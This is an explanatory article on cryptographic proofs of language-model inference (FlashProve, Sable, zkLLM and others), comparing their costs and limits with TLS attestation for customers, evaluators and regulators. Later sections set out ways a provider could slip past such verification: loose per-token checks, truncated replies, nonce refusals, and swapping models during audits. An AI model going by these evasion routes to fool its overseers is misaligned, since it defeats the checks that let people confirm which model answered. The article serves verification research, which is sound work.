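# Cryptographic proof of frontier-model inference and the alternative of trusting the provider

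## What a user of a hosted model cannot check

Most people who use a large language model have no copy of it. The model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it over the internet through a chat page or an API, the interface by which one program calls another. They can't observe inference, the process of running the trained model. Proof of inference is cryptographic evidence that one fixed set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds) produced a given reply from a given prompt. TLS attestation takes less computation but shows only that a named server sent the reply, so the user must still trust the company that runs the server to have used the model it claims.

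### One request and its reply

A small firm might send a supplier's contract to a hosted model and ask which clauses could expose the firm to a penalty. The request contains the name of the model the firm wants, the contract, the question and perhaps a few settings, such as a limit on the reply's length. Seconds later the firm receives a few paragraphs, usually with the name of a model and a count of tokens. Providers charge by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, which is often a short word or part of a longer one.

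A client of a hosted model receives text, along with a model name and a token count that the provider fills in. Solberg (2026) slightly overstates this in *Sable*, a preprint on proofs of inference, by writing that the client receives "text and nothing else". As Ticong remarks in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, a business that sees a model name on a screen learns only what the provider claims.

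*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) points to four places where a provider could depart from a firm's request: the input, the settings, the model and the output.

A provider can easily change the input. Hosted services often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, before the user's message. A provider short of capacity could also drop the first pages of a long contract before passing it to the model. It could also lower the reasoning budget, a setting that limits how much intermediate text the model may write before it answers.

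The provider could save more by changing the model. It could serve a smaller or older one, or heavily quantize the right one, storing each weight in fewer bits (say, four instead of sixteen) to make the model cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate. It could also stop the reply early or return a stored answer to a similar question. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists most of these methods and adds that each saves the provider money and that none shows in the text if used only occasionally.

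*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same worry, that a dishonest provider will bill for an expensive model and run a weak one. An example that Kind quotes shows how strong the incentive can be. A customer pays for Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion weights, and gets Llama-2-7B, which has a tenth as many. Kind also says that OpenAI regularly changes models without telling users, though this need not be an attempt to cheat.

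A firm using a hosted model has few ways to check for itself which model wrote an answer. Reading the answer closely does not help much, because a weaker model can also answer an easy question well. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) calls judgement from the output alone unreliable, even when the replies are of high quality.

Users could check more by rerunning the model on their own hardware, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider that infeasible for large models in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and users cannot do it at all if the provider keeps the weights secret. Even a user with the weights and enough hardware might not reproduce an honest provider's output, as Solberg explains. Models normally compute in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step, and the rounding depends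 on the order of the additions and on which other requests the server handles in the same batch. If these differences change one token, everything after it changes too, so two honest runs can produce different outputs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates such differences by comparing a compact fingerprint of the values inside the model, but whoever makes the comparison also needs the model.

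The firm may also reach the model through an intermediary. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses, encrypts traffic and uses a certificate to assure the user's browser or program that the machine at the other end belongs to the named site. A stranger on the network therefore cannot read the contract or rewrite the reply. Many customers, however, buy access through a routing service, which resells many companies' models through one interface. The customer then has one TLS session with the router, and the router has another with the provider, so the router handles all requests and replies unencrypted. Anthropic names the case of a router that secretly substitutes another model to save money, alongside that of an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens.

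### What a proof consists of

In a proof of inference, a prover produces the evidence and a verifier checks it. The prover is usually the provider, because producing the proof requires the weights. The verifier can be anyone who has the request, the reply, the proof and one other item that the provider must publish in advance.

A weight commitment is a short value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Solberg's version shows roughly how one works. A program encodes the weights, computes a hash of each piece (a short digest that changes unpredictably if any part of the data changes), and repeatedly hashes those hashes together until a single value remains. Nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that leads to the same value. Anyone can recompute the value if the weights are public. If they are secret, the value means little on its own, but it still constrains the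 provider because every later proof must agree with it.

FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, needs a more elaborate commitment, which also hides the weights from anyone who studies the commitment. A client downloads 6.5 megabytes for it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That is short only compared with the weights themselves. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's tests, has about 400 billion weights, which would fill some 200 gigabytes at four bits each.

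When a request arrives, the prover runs the model and obtains a trace, the record of all the run's intermediate values. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace, too many for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) or of the computer around it. The much smaller proof convinces the verifier that a trace exists which starts from the request, follows the model's rules at every step with the committed weights, and ends in the reply. The verifier never receives the whole trace and does not need the weights. With either Solberg's system or FlashProve, it can check the proof in under a minute on an ordinary processor.

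The amount of computation to prove for each token depends on the model's design. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many alternative blocks of weights and sends each token through only a few of them. The weights used for one token are called active parameters. Solberg gives 16.15 billion for Maverick, out of 400.7 billion in total, or about 4%. A headline about a proof for a 400-billion-parameter model can therefore lead readers to greatly overestimate the computation performed per token.

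A proof must be sound to be useful, meaning that a verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability. Solberg bounds the chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for each attempt at a forgery, roughly one in 10³¹, on the usual assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one. The bound has to be that small because a dishonest provider can make and discard proofs in private, then show only the one that passes. Song's threat model allows for 2⁶⁴ such tries. At Solberg's odds, the chance that any of them would succeed is about 2⁻³⁹, less than one in 500 billion.

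Zero knowledge means that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A company whose weights are its main asset is unlikely to publish proofs without this property. Solberg's system lacks it, so each proof reveals a little about the trace, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A busy service could send that many replies in minutes. Solberg therefore offers the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports.

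### Two statements

Write x for the request, y for the reply and W for the committed weights. The evidence that somebody might want then concerns one of two statements:

- S1: the provider's server sent reply y to request x.
- S2: the committed weights W produced y from x.

TLS attestation targets S1. Proof of inference targets S2, which Solberg writes as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the exact procedure for running the model and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. Models commonly pick each token partly by chance, so one request has many legitimate replies, and a provider free to choose r could run the right model repeatedly and send whichever reply suited it. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt in front of the firm's question, x includes that prompt, and a proof has to account for text that the firm never saw.

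A response can come from the provider's server without coming from the model the user requested, because the provider can run a smaller model instead. If the requested model is open, someone else can run the same public weights on the same request and produce a valid proof without involving the provider's server, so the proof doesn't show that the response came from the provider.

Getting from S1 to something like S2 requires the honest-provider assumption, which is that the provider runs the model it names, unaltered, on the request it received. This requires a secure server as well as good intentions. Infobae's account of FlashProve lists detecting a compromised server as one of its uses, and an intruder who controls the server can change a reply before TLS encrypts it. S1 would still be true and the company would have deceived nobody, but the customer would receive a false reply. The assumption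 also identifies the model only by name, while S2 specifies fixed weights. A provider that improves its model in May and keeps the old name has arguably told no lie, but a firm that tested the model in March is no longer using the version it tested.

### Who wants evidence, and against whom

The paying customer distrusts the provider, or the router that sells the provider's model. Ticong describes businesses that evaluate a model for particular tasks, approve it for their staff and could later get a different version. For a customer connected directly to the provider, evidence of S1 adds almost nothing, because the customer's own TLS session has already shown which server replied, so the only doubt is about S2. But a customer who buys through a router, trusts the company that made the model and suspects only the reseller would gain a good deal from evidence that the company's server sent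 this reply to this request.

Some people rely on a model's answer without having made the request themselves. For example, a software supplier shows a client a report in which a well-known model reviews its code and finds no serious weakness. The client distrusts the supplier, who could have made up the report, deleted a paragraph from it or used a cheaper model. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch article, gives this example and that of a company that wants to show that a model approved its business plan. A recording of the supplier's TLS session isn't sufficient proof, because both ends of a session share the keys that protect the data, so the supplier could fabricate the recording. TLS attestation is meant to close that gap. If it works, the client learns what the supplier asked, which model the request named and what the server answered.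 That may be enough for a client who trusts the provider.

An outside evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or for accuracy and publishes the result. The evaluator has reason to distrust the developer on one narrow point, whether the tested model is the one the public gets. Help Net Security describes this as the customer's problem in reverse. The developer might serve a cheaper model after the tests or, as UA.News mentions, a more expensive one during them to raise the scores. S1 does not help against either substitution, because the same company's servers send both the test replies and the public ones. The evaluator needs both sets of replies to verify against the same commitment, which for this purpose need not reveal anything about what is in the weights.

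A regulator also distrusts the provider, and has more reason to, because the rule gives the provider a motive to evade it. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* describes a hypothetical authority that requires a company to prove that it serves only approved models, without inspecting its weights or hardware. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help to check compliance with "AI pacing requirements", that is, limits on how fast companies develop AI. If such a company could answer with S1 and its own assurance about the model, the regulator would be taking the word of the party it is supposed to check. Proof of S2 for a single reply would not be enough either, because the regulator's question covers everything the company serves. The regulator would need proofs for all replies or the right to choose which ones to examine.

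According to Ticong, FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same prompts. Anthropic has announced no plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services. S2 would otherwise be the obvious thing to ask for in all four cases, so the practical question is when S1, together with trust in the provider, is an acceptable substitute.

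## Proving costs from GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

Between 2024 and late 2026, the GPU time needed to prove a language model's work fell by a factor of about 50. Solberg measures this time per token and per parameter, counting only the active parameters in a mixture of experts. By this measure, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and FlashProve took 0.56. Part of the gain comes from faster GPUs. The systems also prove somewhat different statements, so a proving time is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the machine and the number of tokens.

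### From GPT-2 to 13 billion parameters

ZKML, which Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, translates a trained model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic equations that an existing general-purpose proof system can handle. According to Song, ZKML took 3,652 seconds (just over an hour) on a machine with 128 virtual processors to prove GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

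Sun, Li and Zhang designed zkLLM specifically for language models, with its own protocol for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. According to Solberg, their largest test used Llama-2-13B, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The prover took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU to prove inference over 2,048 tokens, after a one-off 986 seconds to commit to the weights.

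Anchuri and colleagues later measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388.3 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to verify, and it occupied 183 kilobytes. The model has about half the parameters of the one measured earlier and took about half the time to prove, which suggests that proving time grows roughly in proportion to model size, although the two teams may have used different machines and prompts. FlashProve's proofs are about a hundred times larger than zkLLM's, and those of Sable, Solberg's system, are larger still.

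In 2025 Qu, Sun and colleagues cut the proving time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds with zkGPT, using a 16-core processor without a GPU. That is nearly 170 times faster than ZKML, but the two teams apparently proved different versions of GPT-2. Song gives 81.3 million parameters for ZKML's version, and Solberg gives 124 million for zkGPT's. The zkGPT team also reported a time of 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Solberg leaves zkGPT out of the comparison per parameter and token because the zkGPT paper does not state the number of tokens processed.

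Despite these results, most people in the field, or at least Pal and colleagues, were still pessimistic about large models in February 2026. Citing zkLLM, they described zero-knowledge verification as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for the large models that customers are most likely to want from a third party.

Two more systems appeared in 2026. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents one that verifies a language model's inference from end to end. The other comes from the company Attestable, whose launch noze examined in August in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Attestable reported 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one Nvidia H100, using a single sequence of about 16,000 tokens. Infobae gives a range of 53 to 77. If each token uses all 31 billion parameters, that is 0.42 to 0.61 picoseconds per parameter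 and token. The speed is believable because FlashProve and Sable achieved something close to it three months later. But Attestable labelled its benchmarks alpha, and as noze pointed out on 12 August, it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat them and had not said which proof system it used. A prover can be very fast if its proofs don't need to be sound, so the speed is weak evidence without a protocol to review.

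noze also warns against dividing one published figure by another. A cryptography preprint from 2025 gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. Set against Attestable's 53 tokens a second, that looks like an 8,000-fold improvement, but the hardware, the model and the conditions all differ, and the ratio measures nothing.

### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

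Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a third party's release of Llama 4 Maverick with four bits per weight, which they ran in integer arithmetic. According to Help Net Security, the hardware was one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of RAM. The model is much too large for the GPU's memory, so the prover loads the weights onto the GPU in segments about the size of one layer.

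The prover works on 24 requests at a time, each a window of 1,024 tokens, and Solberg reports that a batch takes 223 seconds. The headline rate of about 110 tokens a second counts all 24,576 tokens in the batch, including the prompts. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after reading the 1,024 in the window, so a batch certifies 24 token choices. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser criterion, and Ticong reports that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed.

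Each proof is 18.78 megabytes. Checking one takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread and about 17 seconds on 24 threads. Because the extra threads help so little, checking 24 proofs at a time, one per thread, is much faster for a large batch if the computer has enough memory.

Before the first proof, the prover spends 2,324 seconds (about 39 minutes) committing to the weights. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights only for a limited number of uses. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches of 24 requests each, or about 16 million requests, the figure that press accounts mention. One GPU would take almost five years to reach that limit. A provider with a thousand GPUs making proofs would reach it in under two days and then have to repeat the setup, which would still be a negligible part of the total work.

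The proving overhead is the GPU time spent on the proof divided by the GPU time needed to process the same tokens without one. For FlashProve, the baseline is the serving program vLLM processing prompts with the same model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across all runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The higher figure probably reflects a faster baseline, because vLLM uses its GPUs more efficiently when it has more requests to combine. The prover handles 110 tokens a second, so the two ratios imply that vLLM processed roughly 8,000 to 10,000 prompt tokens a second on each GPU. The ratios leave out the 24 processor cores and 290 gigabytes of memory that the prover also uses.

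An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's report. That is about 51 seconds per token, compared with 0.009 seconds for FlashProve in a full batch, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster. FlashProve is only about 54 times faster than zkLLM per parameter. VerInf takes about 3,200 picoseconds per active parameter and token, a hundred times longer than zkLLM, so comparing FlashProve with VerInf makes its speedup look larger. The VerInf comparison does have the advantage that both systems were measured on the same model.

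FlashProve's figures all come from Anthropic's own tests, and Song notes that the technical report has not been peer reviewed. Unlike Attestable's figures, others can check them because the code is public, Meta's weights can be downloaded, and the prover can run on one H100 with enough additional memory.

### Sable on a 32-billion-parameter model

Solberg ran Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. Proving one 4,096-token sequence took 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its 32.5 billion parameters for every token. At a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is 6.4 cents. Proving four such sequences together took 253 seconds, or 4.4 cents each, because they share the work on the weights. These times exclude the commitment to the weights and the roughly 24 minutes the software takes to compile the first time it runs on a machine.

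Proving a longer text costs more per token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents, 57% more than four separate sequences with the same total number of tokens. The proofs are also large, from 135 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte) for the shortest to 346 for the longest. A single processor core checked them in 19 to 40 seconds. Solberg considers that acceptable for an auditor who checks a proof once, but too much to attach to every reply. Sable is also weaker than FlashProve for a company with secret weights, because it lacks zero knowledge and needs about as much GPU time per parameter and token.

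Sable's results for a mixture of experts are much less favourable. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, yet proving 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds, almost as long as for the dense Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg attributes this partly to attention and to the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights, neither of which shrinks when a token uses fewer experts.

| System | Model, with parameters used per token | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
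|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million | – | 128 virtual processors | 3,652 s | – |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | – | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion | 1,000 | – | 14.3 h | about 3,200 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
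| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 |

### Why one prover can have several overheads

Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an inference of Qwen2.5-32B as the inference itself takes. This can't be compared directly with FlashProve's figure of 72 to 94 times because the baselines differ. Solberg's baseline is Sable's own serving program, which runs the model in exact whole-number arithmetic and needs 1.86 seconds to read a 4,096-token sequence and generate 16 tokens. SGLang, a widely used serving program, does the same work in FP8 in about 1.06 seconds. Measured against SGLang, Sable's overhead rises to about 90 times.

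SGLang spends only 0.46 seconds of that time processing the prompt. FlashProve also uses FP8 prompt processing as its baseline. Sable's 92.5 seconds is about 200 times that baseline, and the overhead would fall to nearer 140 times with four sequences in one proof.

The overhead is lower still for generated tokens, because a serving program can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate a reply one token at a time, which uses the GPU far less efficiently. In Solberg's test, with 32 requests running at once, SGLang read prompts at about 9,000 tokens a second but generated only 542. The prover processes both kinds of token at about the same speed, 44 a second, so Sable's overhead for a long reply to a short prompt would be around 12. Overheads of 12, 50, 90 and 200 are all correct for the same prover on the same model. A provider that runs batches much larger than 32 would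 generate tokens faster, which would raise the lowest figure.

Much the same should apply to FlashProve. Its figure of 72 to 94 times probably overstates the burden on a service whose models write thousands of tokens of reasoning for every short question, and is fairly accurate for one that reads long documents and gives short answers.

These ratios leave out the extra GPU time needed to serve an integer model, a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Sable proves an integer model, so a provider has to serve that model too if it wants the proof to match its replies. In Solberg's test with 32 requests at once, the integer model produced 213 tokens a second, including the time to read the prompts, and the FP8 version produced 366. The provider would need about 70% more GPU time before making any proofs. Solberg attributes part of the gap to less mature software, which further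 engineering could presumably improve.

### An estimate for a GPT-4-sized model

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out a proving time for GPT-4 exactly, because OpenAI has not disclosed its size. Suppose that a model of this class uses 200 billion active parameters per token, and that the prompt and reply together come to 1,000 tokens. If the cost is proportional to both numbers, the GPU time is

time = rate × active parameters × tokens.

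At zkLLM's rate of 30.2 picoseconds, proving this would take 6,040 seconds, or about 1 hour and 41 minutes. It would take 112 seconds at FlashProve's rate of 0.56 picoseconds and more than a week at VerInf's rate. The 112 seconds would cost about 8 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour, but that is Solberg's price for a different GPU and may be too low for an H100.

The formula omits several factors, most of which would make the real figure worse. The most important is probably the model's total size. If a model with 200 billion active parameters is a mixture of experts, it may have trillions in total, and the prover has to commit to all of them and move many of them through the GPU. At Sable's rate on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was between 3.4 and 6.3 picoseconds depending on the length and number of sequences, 112 seconds would become 11 to 21 minutes. FlashProve avoided most of this slowdown on a model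 with 400 billion parameters, perhaps because 24 requests share the work on the weights, but no one has shown that it could do so on a model ten times as large, where it would also need more memory.

Length matters for a similar reason. Attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens, but on Sable it makes up about half by 16,384 tokens and most of it beyond that. If the trend in Solberg's timings continued to 131,072 tokens, the length of a fair-sized book, proving would take almost four hours for Qwen2.5-32B, about 35 times as long as for 16,384 tokens. This is hypothetical, because the GPU ran out of memory at 32,768 tokens. The 1,000 tokens in the estimate also have to include everything the model read and wrote, including hidden reasoning, which can easily be many times longer than the reply the customer sees.

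Proving time can differ even between models of the same size and type. Qwen3-32B has the same number of layers as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) instead of 40, and its 4,096-token proof took 32% longer. The estimate also compares rates from different GPUs: Solberg's card has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's A100. The 112-second figure is therefore good enough to show that proving a GPT-4-sized model now takes minutes instead of hours, but it is too rough to base a budget on.

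### How long one proof takes

The 112 seconds are GPU time per request in a full batch, not the time a customer waits. FlashProve's batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, so the GPU averages one proof every 9.3 seconds. But a customer may have to wait the full 223 seconds, plus the time it takes to collect 24 requests.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to produce a single unbatched proof on an H100. Compared with a proof in a batch, that proof reaches the customer in about a quarter of the time but uses more than six times as much GPU time. A provider therefore has to choose between saving GPU time and delivering proofs quickly. More GPUs would let it produce more proofs per hour, but each proof would take just as long unless the prover can divide it among several machines.

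By the same proportions, a single proof for the GPT-4-sized model would take about 12 minutes, and a batch of 24 would take 45 minutes. The customer then has to download the proof and spend another 20 seconds or so checking it. The provider can still send the reply immediately and prove it later. A late proof doesn't help a program that acts on the reply within a second, but it would work well for a firm that wants to file a contract review with evidence attached.

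### Chat replies, audits and treaties

It was fair to call all of these systems impractical in 2024. Whether it still is depends on who wants proofs and how many they need.

Proving every chat reply remains impractical. At FlashProve's overhead, a service that keeps 100 GPUs busy reading prompts would need another 7,200 to 9,400 to prove the work. A lower overhead on generated tokens would reduce that number, but even a tenth as many would mean 720 to 940 extra GPUs. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, as Infobae reports, which would rule out most long conversations and, in nearly every case, the supplier's contract. For an open model, Sable could cover a 16,000-token contract for 28 cents and under seven minutes of GPU time. A firm might pay that for an important document, but it would make little sense to pay it for every question its staff ask.

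Customers of open models can use a method that takes less computation if they only want to convince themselves. In the scheme by Merbaum and colleagues, the server multiplies the model's large matrices, while the customer's computer does the smaller remaining steps and checks the server's results. An error-correcting code spreads any single wrong entry in a product over many positions, so the computer can check the product by testing a few random combinations of its entries instead of redoing the multiplication. The server does almost no extra work. On a connection of one gigabit per second, a laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 tokens a second with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU generated 24 to 33, which is fast enough for chat. The method needs public weights, so it doesn't help customers of a company like Anthropic. It also leaves the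 customer with a stream of intermediate results instead of a compact proof to show to somebody else.

Proving the answers in an audit would be inexpensive. If an evaluator wanted proofs for 1,000 test questions, each short enough for FlashProve's window, the provider would need 42 batches. These would take about 2.6 hours on one H100, plus 39 minutes for setup if not already done. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the total including setup would be about $8, and it would still be small at several times that price. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes. Checking them one after another would take the evaluator nearly five hours, but checking 24 at a time on separate threads would take about 15 minutes. For the GPT-4-sized model, the estimate of 112 seconds per question gives about 31 hours of GPU time, or $78. At VerInf's speed, the first example would take about 20 months.

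Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse audits that use short tests, though it was never the only obstacle. Tests that need long documents or many steps are still impractical. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a workshop that discussed how to show which version of a model is running, describes the task as apparently tractable with current methods and commercially useful. FlashProve's figures support that view, at least for a provider willing to cooperate.

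One proposal for verifying international agreements on frontier AI sets a much stricter limit, an overhead in single-digit percentages, on the grounds that developers could not rationally accept more at frontier costs. The proposal concerns training, where the proof must also cover the adjustment of the weights, which neither FlashProve nor Sable attempts. If the same limit applied to inference, an overhead of 72 to 94 times, or 7,200% to 9,400%, would be roughly a thousand times too high. Serving Sable's integer model takes about 70% more GPU time than serving the FP8 version, so it would exceed the limit even without proofs.

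A thousandfold reduction in proving overhead would far exceed the entire improvement since zkLLM. Higher overhead might be acceptable under a treaty, since governments have spent heavily on verification in other fields and an inspector has less need than a customer for proof of everything. To keep overhead under 10% at FlashProve's current speed, a provider could prove only about one token in a thousand.

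## What a valid proof leaves unproved

FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about an integer version of a model, while providers normally serve a floating-point version. The two often output different words, so even a valid proof may be about a slightly different model from the one a customer tested.

### The integer model and the served model

Sable's software makes an integer model by rounding the weights, and most of the values they multiply, to eight bits. It also replaces functions such as the exponential with lookup tables. Each step then has only one correct result, so two correctly executed runs always produce the same output, but the model loses some accuracy.

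Solberg measured the loss on three open models. One measure was perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Another was how often two versions of a model share the same greedy token, the one ranked highest. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Version | Perplexity above original | Same greedy token | MMLU | GSM8K |
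|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | FP8 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Integer | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16-bit original | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Integer | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16-bit original | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
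| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Integer | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer models lose at most 1.7 points on the two tests, which a firm that wants a contract summarized would probably not notice. But models with similar scores can behave quite differently. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original.

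More precise numbers would recover part of the loss. Solberg traces about a third of Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity gap to the eight-bit queries and keys, which attention uses to match tokens. Using 12 bits for them would increase proving time by an estimated 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384. The rest of the gap comes from steps that Solberg did not vary.

FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit Llama 4 Maverick produce different greedy tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4% in another. Solberg, who reports these figures, adds that the FlashProve team ran no task benchmark, so it is unclear how much worse the integer model's answers are.

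A difference of 6.8% per token adds up quickly over a reply. If each token is treated as independent, the chance that all the tokens of a 100-token reply match is

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09%. At 9.4% it is about 0.005%. These are rough figures, because disagreements probably cluster where the model is nearly undecided, and a model's own replies may be easier for it to predict than Wikipedia articles are. A direct test gave a similar result, though. According to Ticong, researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none of them matched the integer model's greedy token at every position. If those replies averaged 100 tokens, the estimate would have predicted 0.17 complete matches among them.

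A strict check would therefore reject nearly every honest reply from the ordinary model, and the customer couldn't tell these rejections from those caused by a substituted model. A provider could solve this by serving the integer model to everyone, but that would reduce accuracy somewhat and use more GPU time.

FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply against a looser criterion. A token passes if it stays within configured limits, even if it isn't the integer model's first choice. Ticong points out that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated. A smaller model from the same family might write a reply whose every token is plausible enough under the committed model to pass. The provider could then run the more expensive committed model only for replies that somebody asked it to prove.

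The looser rule also lets the provider choose between replies. If two tokens would pass at each of ten positions, and the choices don't affect one another, 1,024 replies would pass. Some of the differences could matter a great deal, since "likely" and "unlikely" can both be plausible next words in a sentence about legal risk. A customer would need to know the rule's limits before relying on the proof, because they determine how much choice the provider has. Song proposes checking the floating-point computation within a margin for rounding, which would avoid the integer model.

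### How much of a reply a proof covers

FlashProve's default proof of a single token doesn't verify where the 1,024 tokens in the window came from. Another model or a person could have written all of them, and the proof would still be valid. To check every token of a 300-token reply this strictly, the provider would have to make 300 proofs, which would take about 48 minutes on one H100 and fill 5.6 gigabytes. The practical options are to check one token strictly or all 300 loosely.

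FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a model makes when sampling tokens. Sable does, and it computes the seed for those choices from the request, the settings, the weight commitment and a random number, or nonce, that the customer supplies. The provider therefore can't choose the seed, but it could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a new nonce that produces a favourable reply. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or send the nonce only once the server is obliged to answer.

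A provider could also cut a reply short. Suppose the model's full answer about the contract lists a penalty in clause 4 and another in clause 11. If the provider stops after clause 4, the model would still have written every token the firm receives. Sable's statement rules this out by requiring the reply to end with an end-of-reply token or reach the agreed maximum length. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts the truncated answer as a valid shorter reply.

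Sable's verifier needs the entire sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and rejects a proof that covers a hidden prefix. That protects the customer from secret instructions, but a provider that wants to keep its system prompt confidential can't use Sable. Neither can a provider that hides the model's reasoning, because the statement being proved includes every generated token. Song's design would let the provider commit to a hidden prompt in advance and prove that it used that prompt. The customer would know that the instructions had not changed, but not whether they told the model to recommend the provider's own products.

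Many replies also depend on material from outside the model. If a model searches the web before answering, the proof takes the search results as input and doesn't show that they are true or came from the site listed. Song says that FlashProve-Next does not cover the truth of tool outputs. Its first version also excludes text from other models, such as a summary of the main model's reasoning, though a separate commitment could cover each of those models.

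### What a commitment identifies

Suppose a company publishes a commitment to a model's weights and labels it "GPT-4". Valid proofs would show that those weights produced every reply. They wouldn't show that the company had served the same weights under that name a year earlier, or that the weights were any good.

The customer also has to get the commitment from a reliable source. A dishonest router could send a cheap model's reply along with that model's commitment, and the proof would still verify. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. Solberg proposes a registry that publishes the commitment when the model is released, together with a digest of the lookup tables and other constants. Without the digest, a server could change the model's behaviour by choosing its own tables, even if it left the weights alone.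 For an open model, anyone can recompute both values from the published files, so customers don't have to trust the registry.

Even when a model is closed, customers can learn something about the committed model from an evaluation. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that a provider run its model on a test set and prove that each answer came from weights with a particular hash. Anyone could then confirm the score without seeing the weights. When a customer later used the model, the provider would prove the reply against the same hash, showing that it came from the model with the published score.

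South and colleagues tried this on small models, including a classifier for images of handwritten digits and a small copy of GPT-2. They also described a further proof that would reveal the overall score but keep the individual answers private. To limit the computation, they suggested proving only the replies that a customer challenges. Each challenge covers one reply, but challenging replies at random would give some assurance about the others.

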